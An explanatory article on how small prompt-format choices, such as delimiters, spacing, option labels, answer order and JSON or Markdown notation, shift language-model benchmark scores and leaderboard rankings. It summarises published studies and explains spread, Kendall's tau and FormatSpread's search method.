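# How trivial prompt formatting choices change the ranking of language models

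## What a benchmark leaves unspecified

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots run on these models, and people usually compare them using a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 four-option questions from 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions. A model's score is normally its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right, and a leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score.

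A benchmark fixes the questions and answers but leaves open the prompt format, which includes whether the word "Question" goes in front, whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers, and what separates one item from the next. Most of these choices look too small to matter, but they can change a model's score by more than the gap to its nearest rival. When they do, the ranking partly reflects the choice of format.

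Companies choose models by leaderboard position, and *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) says this choice is often the most costly decision of a project. Developers advertise their positions, and researchers cite them as evidence that a method works. Safety evaluators also use this kind of score. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists assessing a model's cyber misuse risk among the reasons to run an evaluation, so a score can affect whether a model is judged to cross a danger threshold.

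### From a dataset row to a rank

Take an invented question. In the dataset it is a row with three columns:

```
question: Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
choices:  copper, mercury, tin, zinc
answer:   the second choice
```

The row contains no word "Question", no letters A to D and no request for an answer. Those come from a template, a fixed text with slots into which software inserts each row in turn. The software, together with its settings, is the harness: it builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the replies. One widely used harness is EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. With its default multiple-choice template and one worked example, the model receives this:

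```
Question: Which of these animals is a bird?
A. bat
B. trout
C. penguin
D. moth
Answer: C

Question: Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
A. copper
B. mercury
C. tin
D. zinc
Answer:
```

The bird question is a few-shot example, a solved question that shows the model what an answer should look like. Evaluators usually give five for MMLU and none on many newer tests, which makes those tests "zero-shot". The blank line between the two questions is a delimiter.

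The harness can then take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability (likelihood scoring), or let the model write a reply and search it for an answer (generation scoring). If the answer is B, the question counts as one, and otherwise as zero. The score is the average over all questions.

A benchmark can even leave open how to average the scores. On MMLU, an evaluator can average over all 14,042 questions, or average within each of the 57 subjects first and then across them, which gives small subjects the same weight as large ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) chose the average over subjects for *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, and noted that the choice seldom makes a big difference.

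The last step is to rank the models. Suppose the model gets 712 of 1,000 questions right, for a score of 71.2, and its two rivals score 71.9 and 70.8. It ranks second, but eight more right answers would put it first, and five fewer would put it last.

Multiple choice is the simplest case, and some current leaderboards have moved away from it. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1) is a weighted average of nine evaluations, none of them multiple-choice. Models write open answers, change code or produce files. These tasks involve at least as many formatting decisions. For example, someone had to lay out the published prompt for one of the office-work tests, which is several hundred words long.

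### One question in two layouts

Here is the same prompt again, with the same two questions, the same options in the same order and the same worked answer:

```
QUESTION - Which of these animals is a bird?
(I) bat; (II) trout; (III) penguin; (IV) moth
ANSWER - III
---
QUESTION - Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
(I) copper; (II) mercury; (III) tin; (IV) zinc
ANSWER -
```

The earlier version is Layout 1, and this one is Layout 2. The table lists the parts of the prompt, most of which are separate settings in the *Prompt Formats* guide of lm-evaluation-harness. Layout 1 follows the guide's defaults.

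| Part of the prompt | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the top | none | none | no |
| Casing of the field names | Question, Answer | QUESTION, ANSWER | yes |
| Separator after a field name | colon | space and hyphen | yes |
| Option labels | A, B, C, D | I, II, III, IV | yes |
| Wrapping of the labels | full stop after | round brackets | yes |
| Between two options | line break | semicolon and space | yes |
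| Between question, options and answer field | line break | line break | no |
| Between the answer field and the answer | one space | one space | no |
| Between few-shot examples | blank line | line of three hyphens | yes |

A person who knows about mercury will answer both versions correctly and may not notice the change. A model, however, receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks), and each of the six differences changes that sequence. Even with only two settings each, the six parts allow 2⁶ = 64 layouts of one question, all with the same meaning.

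For models trained for conversation, the evaluator must decide whether the harness wraps the prompt in the special markers that separate user from assistant in the model's training data. According to the *Chat Templates* guide of lm-evaluation-harness, turning this wrapping on also removes the single space before the answer, so one setting changes two parts of the prompt.

Different harnesses make different choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond in *Why benchmarking is hard*. The "temperature" in the last column controls how random the model's choice of words is.

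| Harness | Labels | Text around the question | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | (A) | asks for the correct answer; closes with "Let's think step by step" | 0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | A) | opens with a required form for the last line and a request to think step by step | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | (A) | question first, then a request for a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | A) | as simple-evals, without the step-by-step request | 0.5 |

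All four would report their result as a GPQA Diamond score. Readers often cannot find out which set-up produced a given number. On its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot tell which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

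Gu and colleagues collected six published scores for the model Llama2-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and these range from 43.2 to 53.7. The sources also differed in the number of few-shot examples and in the scoring method, so the gap does not measure the effect of format alone. It does show that a benchmark's name does not specify how a score was measured. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

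### Format, wording and content

In the table of harnesses, only the labels column purely concerns format. Asking a model to think step by step changes the wording of the prompt, and arguably the task. Research on "prompt sensitivity" routinely conflates changes of format, wording and task, so it helps to define three terms.

A change of *format* alters the layout but not the words, as between Layouts 1 and 2. A change of *wording* paraphrases the question, for example as "Which of the following metals is a liquid at room temperature?" A change of *content* alters what the question presents to the model, as a typo ("liqiud") or a new number does. If the question asks which of the four metals is liquid at 400 degrees Celsius, the right answer is tin, since mercury has boiled away and zinc has not yet melted.

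Formatting changes, paraphrases, and edits such as typos or new numbers are worth separating because a drop in score would mean something different in each case. Replacing a colon with a hyphen doesn't make a question harder, but paraphrasing it sometimes does. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had a language model write thousands of paraphrased instructions, then checked them by hand and discarded about one in ten for one benchmark and nearly one in six for another. Typos and new numbers make questions harder often enough that a lower score may be reasonable.

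Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, drew the line around format most strictly. They wrote a small grammar in which each field of a prompt has the form

f(d) s ⟨text⟩

where d is the field's name, f sets its casing, s is the separator and ⟨text⟩ is the slot. A further string joins the fields, and lists get a numbering style and a wrapper. Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same field names. "QUESTION - " is therefore equivalent to "Question: ", and "Q: " is not, because the name itself has changed. Gu and colleagues treat "Q:" against "Question:" as an ordinary formatting choice. Either convention will do, provided that the reader knows which one a study used.

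Under these definitions, Sclar and colleagues tested only format, holding the few-shot examples and their order constant. Mizrahi and colleagues tested wording. Alzahrani and colleagues changed format by varying the labels and order of the options, but they also tried other scoring methods and small wording changes, such as "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:". *Brittlebench* (2026) combines typos with padding such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks, so any average over all its changes mixes content with format.

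Option order is a matter of format only if the options are independent of one another, which they are not when option D reads "All of the above". Alzahrani and colleagues repaired such questions by hand in three MMLU subjects before shuffling the options.

### Scores, ranks and Kendall's tau

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, score 80, 76, 71 and 65 with Layout 1, and Layout 2 lowers each score by ten points. The new scores are 70, 66, 61 and 55, so the ranking stays the same.

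Suppose instead that Layout 2 lowers A's score by six points and C's by seven, and leaves B's and D's unchanged. The scores for A, B, C and D become 74, 76, 64 and 65. The total drop is 13 points, compared with 40 before, but B now leads A and D leads C. A format that lowers every model's score equally does not change the ranking. Only the part of a format's effect that differs between models, the model-format interaction, can reorder them. A rank reversal occurs when one model beats another under one format and loses to it under a different one.

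So two measures are needed, one for scores and one for ranks. The *spread* of a model on a benchmark is its highest score minus its lowest across a set of formats:

spread = max s(p) − min s(p), over all formats p in the set

In the first case above, each model has a spread of 10 points over the two layouts. In the second case, the spreads are 6, 0, 7 and 0. A spread depends on the set of formats tested. Adding a format can raise the spread but never lower it, so a spread over ten formats is not comparable to one over five hundred. Each spread also describes only one model, so the ranking can stay the same across formats even when the spreads are very large.

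*Kendall's tau* measures how far two rankings agree. Take every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they do, the pair is alike; if not, it is unlike. Then, provided there are no ties,

tau = (pairs alike − pairs unlike) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four models form six pairs. The orders ABCD and BADC from the second case agree on four pairs (AC, AD, BC and BD) and disagree on two (AB and CD), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

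Published tau values need care because papers calculate them differently. Mizrahi and colleagues use tau-b, a variant for rankings with ties, which divides the same difference by √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where P and Q count the pairs that the two rankings order alike and differently, and T and U count the ties in each ranking. Alzahrani and colleagues report (tau + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. On their scale the example scores 0.67, which is the share of pairs ordered alike. They describe a shift as major when the value is 0.75 or lower, equivalent to an ordinary tau of 0.5 or lower.

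Tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a swap happens. BACD and ABDC both have a tau of 0.67 against ABCD, although the first has a new winner and the second only swaps the bottom two models. The size of the score gap between the swapped models doesn't affect tau either, whether it was a tenth of a point or twenty points.

The most natural remedy is to give every model the same template. Artificial Analysis does this, testing all models under identical conditions. A common template removes discrepancies between harnesses, but it makes the ranking independent of format only if it affects every model's score equally. Running the same template again cannot show whether it does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes such a re-run as a test of repeatability and reserves the term "robustness" for tests that change the template. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation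 and Science wants scoring to be the same for all models in every case, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a model's score on a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of its ability.

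## Separators, spacing and the layout of examples

Several papers from 2020 had already found that a prompt's template strongly affects a model's score, and in 2021 two studies found the same for the order of few-shot examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 four film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and asked it to label another. Changing only the order of the examples could move the accuracy of the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the day. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. An order that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter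 GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the effect to GPT-3's bias towards certain answers. The model tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words common in its training data. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although half were positive.

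Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the model's bias toward a label and corrects for it. The evaluator puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the test sentence would go. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative, while an unbiased model would give each label 50%. The evaluator then divides the probability of each label on real inputs by that label's figure for "N/A". A review that GPT-3 rates 60% positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label changes to negative.

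Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that scores still varied widely with the order of the examples. They also found that the rankings of the 24 orders were almost uncorrelated between the GPT-3 versions with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters (rank correlation 0.05). *Order Matters* (2025) reports that universally good orders are difficult to identify. A fixed order of examples may therefore suit only one of the models being compared.

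### How FormatSpread searches the formats

Sclar and colleagues studied the separators, spacing, casing and numbering around the examples rather than the order of the examples. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates formats with the same meaning and searches for those with the best and worst scores.

The formats come from the grammar described earlier, and the evaluator supplies its lists of permitted casings, separators and other elements. Sclar and colleagues chose values typical of formats people write: four casings, six numbering styles (such as 1, A, a and Roman numerals), six wrappers (such as "(A)", "A." and "[A]"), and longer lists of separators and joining strings. A few rules keep the results natural. For instance, something must separate a field name from its text, and fields that share a line cannot contain line breaks. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any instruction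 that mentions them changes too.

FormatSpread then samples n formats from the grammar. If m(p) is the model's accuracy on the whole dataset with format p, the *performance interval* is

[min m(p), max m(p)], over the n sampled formats

and the spread is its width. Measuring m(p) in full for 320 formats and 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model runs for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines with a limited number of coins. Here each format is a machine and each question a coin. The method keeps a probability distribution for each format's true accuracy and works in rounds:

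1. Draw one random value from every format's distribution.
2. Take the format with the highest draw and run it on a small batch of new questions, such as 20.
3. Update that format's distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
4. Continue until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half looking for the worst format, taking the lowest draw each time.

Each format's distribution is Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). At the start, β is 5 and α is 5x/(1 − x) but at least 1.1, where x is the model's accuracy with the task's original format. If x is 0.6, α is 7.5 and the mean is 0.6, so every format starts with the original's score as the best guess. Each right answer adds 1 to α, and each wrong answer adds 1 to β. A format that gets 8 of its first 20 questions right moves to Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 0.48, and one that gets 15 right moves to Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69.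 The value drawn from the second format's distribution will usually be higher, so that format will receive more questions. The first will still receive some, because its low score may have been bad luck.

In a test with 320 formats and 51,200 runs per task, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

### What FormatSpread found

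Sclar and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-2, the open model Falcon and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all in use in 2023. They used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions.

| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon, several sizes | 10 | likelihood | 7.5 | 76 (LLaMA-2-13B) |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 320 | likelihood | 17.1 | 87.6 |
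| GPT-3.5 | 320 | generation | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The first two rows differ in the number of formats, and going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by five points or more on about 17% of tasks. GPT-3.5 was scored on whether its reply began with the right answer, because OpenAI did not give access to the full probabilities. With that stricter scoring, the open models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points over ten formats, partly because some formats led them to give no valid answer. GPT-3.5 therefore seems steadier, with a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, though its spread was still 14.8 points or more on a quarter of the tasks.

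Part of any spread between formats is due to chance. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so ten equally good formats with independent errors would show a gap of about five points between the highest and lowest scores. The gap due to chance should be smaller in practice, because all the formats are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated. Even so, a median spread of 7.5 points probably overstates the effect of format somewhat, though chance cannot produce a spread of 76 points.

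Very small edits caused some of the largest differences. In one task, the model sorts short passages by the type of stereotype they contain. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% with likelihood scoring, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% with generation scoring. In another task, changing the field names from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

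Sclar and colleagues looked for rules behind such jumps and found few. Across 500 random formats per task, the separator after a field name and the numbering style were the only choices that often predicted accuracy on their own. Casing almost never did, and wrappers never did. They also made two successive small edits to a format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a series of small improvements to reach a good format, so FormatSpread samples widely instead.

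Sclar and colleagues estimated how often a change of format reverses the ranking of two models. When one model beat another by at least two points under one format, the probability that the other won by at least two points under a different format was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Both the original lead and the opposite one were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second. Each comparison concerns a single task, and an average over many tasks could be more stable.

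The reversals occur because which format works better depends on the model. If one format beats another for LLaMA-2-7B, it also wins for LLaMA-2-13B only 57.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The figure is 55.9% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and only 61.1% even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version. These figures correspond to Kendall's tau values of roughly 0.15, 0.12 and 0.22 between the two models' rankings of the formats. Searching for a neutral format therefore looks hopeless, at least for these models.

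### Thirty delimiters

FormatSpread changes many parts of the prompt at once, and some later work changes still more. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes the dataset DOVE as combining changes to delimiters, option labels, wording and examples. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between few-shot examples. It used lm-evaluation-harness to test the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols.

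The table shows MMLU accuracy for three small open models under five of the thirty delimiters. All three are "instruct" versions, trained to follow instructions in conversation.

| Delimiter | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | Gemma, Qwen, Llama |
| exclamation mark | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.2 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| number sign (#) | 38.8 | 41.5 | 49.2 | Gemma, Qwen, Llama |
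| dollar sign | 43.4 | 40.1 | 44.6 | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| question mark | 34.1 | 43.9 | 30.8 | Qwen, Llama, Gemma |
| *Spread over all 30* | *18.3* | *25.0* | *29.4* | |

Su and colleagues report a spread of 23.5 points for Qwen, with the number sign as its worst delimiter, but their full results include a lower score for the dollar sign. The "±23%" in the abstract is also a spread, meaning about 23 points between the best and worst delimiters, not 23 points either side of an average.

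The rankings under the dollar sign and the question mark are exact opposites, with a tau of −1. All three models had the same questions, examples and delimiter each time, so a shared template did not prevent the reversal. When all three models share a delimiter, Qwen leads under 25 of the thirty, Gemma under five and Llama under none. The claim in the paper's abstract that a change of delimiter can "put any model in the lead" is therefore true of Llama only if the models do not all use the same delimiter, for example with a line break for Llama (52.0) and a number sign for the other two (41.5 and 49.2). A developer could arrange this on purpose.

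The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so one bad delimiter can make it large. On commonsense-QA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma's spread is 16.4 points. It scores 65.0 with the question mark and between 79.0 and 81.4 with the other 29 delimiters. Without the question mark, the spread would be 2.4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0 with the question mark to 78.6 with the at sign. Its mean score was 69.3, with a standard deviation of 8.8. It also did badly with the colon, scoring 48.9, but scored between 61.0 and 78.6 with the other 28 delimiters.

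Su and colleagues could not read GPT-4o's answer probabilities, so they had it write replies. The harness's filter failed to parse these correctly, so they extracted the answers with their own filter. That filter may also have missed answers, which could account for some of GPT-4o's lowest scores and makes its 45.6-point spread hard to compare with the open models' spreads. But the delimiters also ranked differently. The exclamation mark was the best or second-best delimiter on MMLU for every open model, and the third worst for GPT-4o.

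Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU (16.1 points against 18.3) and ARC-Challenge (2.6 against 5.8), but a larger one on commonsense-QA (40.0 against 29.1). Su and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem. Even so, the gap in ability between these two models was large enough to preserve their ranking. On MMLU, the 70B model's worst score (64.2) is well above the 8B model's best (52.0), and on commonsense-QA the 70B model scores higher whenever both use the same delimiter.

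Adding more examples to the prompt did not remove the effect of the separator. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B between two and ten examples on Banking77, where the task is to identify the purpose of a bank customer's message. Its accuracy ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

### How far the delimiter results carry over

Su and colleagues' set-up may have enlarged the effect. They put the examples and the question together in the user's message of a chat template, as a person typing into a chatbot would. They say they wanted a consistent and realistic procedure rather than each model's best score, and the scores are low. Llama-3.1-8B scores at most 52.0 on MMLU, while in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of spaces in multiple-choice prompts, the same model scores 67.3 or more without any examples. If the layout already lowers a model's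 accuracy, a further change may affect it more.

One of their side experiments also produced much smaller spreads. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public instruction dataset, once with the usual line breaks in its chat template and once with randomly chosen delimiters in their place. They report that the random delimiters did not help, as the spread on MMLU was 1.2 points after ordinary training and 2.2 after training with random delimiters. It is not clear why this small model was so much steadier than the larger ones.

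To see what a delimiter changes inside a model, Su and colleagues used a simpler task, in which the model has to find the value for one key in a list of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then estimated how much weight the model gave to each key by removing pieces of the input and measuring how the output changed. The right key received 25% more weight when the entries were separated by line breaks than by spaces, a highly significant difference. This fits the idea that a good delimiter helps a model find the relevant example, but the comparison covers only one model and two delimiters, and it does not explain why an exclamation mark works so well. Line breaks may work well partly because they are familiar, since they made up 67% of the delimiters counted in a public training set.

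Sclar and colleagues had earlier found that a prompt's format can be reliably identified from a model's internal state. They recorded LLaMA-2-7B's state at the end of each prompt and trained a simple classifier to predict which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they tried.

Models may have trouble telling where one example ends, so Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating that the examples were "separated by" the chosen character. They left out Gemma, which has no system prompt, and averaged the other models' scores over all thirty delimiters. The average MMLU score rose by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 3 for each of the two Llama models. On commonsense-QA it rose by 27.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. These larger gains may come partly from having an introduction at all, because the commonsense-QA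 prompt had none before, whereas on MMLU the new line replaced an existing one.

A higher average is not the same as a smaller spread, however. The full results give these spreads:

| Model and benchmark | Delimiter not named | Delimiter named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense-QA | 29.1 | 46.4 |
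| Llama-3.1-70B, commonsense-QA | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Naming the delimiter in the prompt kept Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU whichever delimiter each model used. Without the name, Llama scored higher when both used the dollar sign. With it, Qwen's worst score (53.7) was higher than Llama's best (52.1). Each model's scores still varied widely across delimiters, but the gap between the two models had grown.

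### How a space becomes a different input

Invisible characters can matter as much as punctuation marks, because they also change the tokens a model receives. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which every token has a number. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space before it is token 423. The model has to learn from its training data that these two numbers stand for the same letter.

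Multiple-choice prompts often end in "Answer:", and in ordinary text a space follows the colon. The evaluator can put that space at the end of the prompt or at the start of the answer:

```
prompt ends "Answer: "    the answer is "D"     (token 35)
prompt ends "Answer:"     the answer is " D"    (token 423)
```

The space before an answer can belong to the prompt or to the answer, and the text looks the same either way. *Mind the Gap* compares the two placements on 15 open models, using likelihood scoring on MMLU. Every model scored higher when the space belonged to the answer, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of the 15. The placement also changed which model came first. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9. With the space in the answer, Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6. Leads this small could be chance, since an MMLU score has a standard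 error of about 0.3 points, but a leaderboard would still have shown a different model on top. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, the placement changed Qwen 2.5 72B's score by over 11 points.

A control test supports tokenization as the cause. When the options have numbers instead of letters, the tokenizer splits the space and the digit into two tokens, so the model receives the same input whether the prompt ends before or after the space. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2 in both cases with numbers, compared with 61.5 and 63.9 with letters. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

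Putting the space in the answer works better because tokenizers normally attach a space to the word after it, so " D" is a common token, while a lone space followed by "D" is a rare sequence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, study this as the "partial token problem", which arises when a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token. They give a small model the text " natural language processin", and it assigns the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training data " processing" was always a single token, so the separate pieces " process" and "in" are evidence that the word is not "processing".

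Punctuation can merge with neighbouring characters in the same way. Xu and colleagues note that "():", which is common in Python code, forms a single token. With most of the tokenizers they examined, at least half of the punctuation marks in code ended partway through a longer token. Swapping one punctuation mark in a template for another may therefore also change the tokens on either side of it.

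Harnesses can guard against part of this. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that lm-evaluation-harness moves any space at the end of the prompt into the answer. A more general fix, "token healing", deletes the prompt's last token and has the model generate that part again, with the constraint that the new text must match the deleted text. Xu and colleagues had models repeat a sentence from a prompt that broke off mid-token. Token healing gave mixed results, while a newer method that considers every possible way of splitting the prompt into tokens raised accuracy to 100%.

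Chat models largely avoid the problem of a token being cut off at the end of the prompt. As *SuperBPE* (2025) points out, special tokens separate the user's text from the model's reply, so no ordinary token can span the two. But Su and colleagues still found large effects when they used chat templates. Their delimiters were in the middle of the prompt, so a token cut off at the end cannot explain those effects.

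### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

Evaluators also choose a notation for the whole prompt. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote the same prompts as plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings with number signs), and in YAML and JSON, two notations programmers use for structured data. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table below shows only one GPT-3.5 version because the two scored similarly on both benchmarks. HumanEval consists of 164 Python programming problems.

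| Benchmark and model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 (June 2023) | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 77.8 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 81.0 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 73.9 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 40.2 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 (June 2023) | 76.2 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 22.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 82.9 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

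On MMLU, JSON was the best notation for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4, but the GPT-4 models stayed at least 14 points ahead of GPT-3.5 in every notation. The two GPT-4 versions were much closer to each other, and their order changed with the notation. The November version led by 0.4 points in plain text and trailed by 3.9 in JSON. Format alone does not account for all of this, because the wording of the prompts sometimes changed slightly along with the notation. In a task on financial documents, for instance, the plain-text and Markdown prompts introduce the document with different sentences.

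The largest reversal in the table is on HumanEval, where the June version of GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 21 points or more in three notations but lost by 38 points in JSON. He and colleagues read the replies and found that this version of GPT-4, when given the JSON prompt, usually wrote out its reasoning, then stopped without writing any code. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found, across 140,000 replies from four models, that differences in accuracy between prompt layouts depended strongly on whether the scorer could extract an answer.

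## The order and labels of answer options

The order and labels of the options in a multiple-choice prompt can affect scores because a model has to choose an option even when it lacks the information to answer correctly, and its guesses are rarely spread evenly. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose options in a particular place in the list, such as the first or the last, while *label bias* is a tendency to choose a particular symbol, such as "A", wherever it appears. In an ordinary prompt A always comes first, so a model that chooses A too often could have either bias or both.

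How much a bias toward one option helps a model's score depends on how often that option is correct. Suppose Model X can answer 60 of 100 questions and picks A for the other 40. Model Y can answer 64 and spreads its 36 guesses evenly over four options, so 9 of them are right.

| Share of correct answers at A | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 73 | Y |
| 25% | 70 | 73 | Y |
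| 40% | 76 | 73 | X |
| all | 100 | 73 | X |

Model Y knows more, but Model X leads once A holds more than 32.5% of the correct answers.

The correct answers in MMLU are spread almost evenly across the four options. Alzahrani and colleagues found that A is correct for 22.9% of the questions and D for 26.9%. Model X would therefore gain 1.6 points by guessing D instead of A. Individual subjects are much less even. In high-school statistics, D is correct for 102 of 216 questions and A for only 33. Benchmarks with questions written by language models may also have skewed answer keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models tended to put the correct answer at A, and that nearly all the models tested used D too rarely.

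Spreading the correct answers evenly across the answer positions removes much of the advantage a model can gain by favoring one position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) compared an ordinary run on a roughly balanced test with four runs that put every correct answer in the same position, first A, then B, C and D. Some models avoided D, but scores on the ordinary run were very close to the average of the other four.

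### The first measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and OpenAI's older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to search for the option order that helped the model most on each question and the one that hurt it most. GPT-4 scored 84.3 on CommonsenseQA with the original order, 71.7 with the worst orders and 94.6 with the best. On a set of logic puzzles, InstructGPT scored 24.6 with the worst orders and 98.7 with the best.

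No leaderboard would show such scores, because they require choosing a separate order for each question while knowing the correct answer. The puzzles have three options, so there are six possible orders. A model that guessed at random under each order would answer 91% of the questions correctly at least once. The range is better read as a measure of how many answers reordering can change.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that the order of the options affects a model's answer when it is uncertain between two or three of them. For example, one such question asks what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". The effect was strongest when the model's top two options were listed first and last, and weakest when they were adjacent.

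Later work supports the claim that option order matters most when a model is uncertain. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. Reordering mostly changed answers on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of questions affected.

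In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. The table shows four of the six models for which they list the resulting scores.

| Model | Original key | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
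| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-trained | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

A different model leads at each of the four placements, even with the other two models included. The lead at B is only a tenth of a point and could be chance, but the other leads are larger. The instruction-trained Falcon ranks last of the six with the original key and first when every correct answer is at D.

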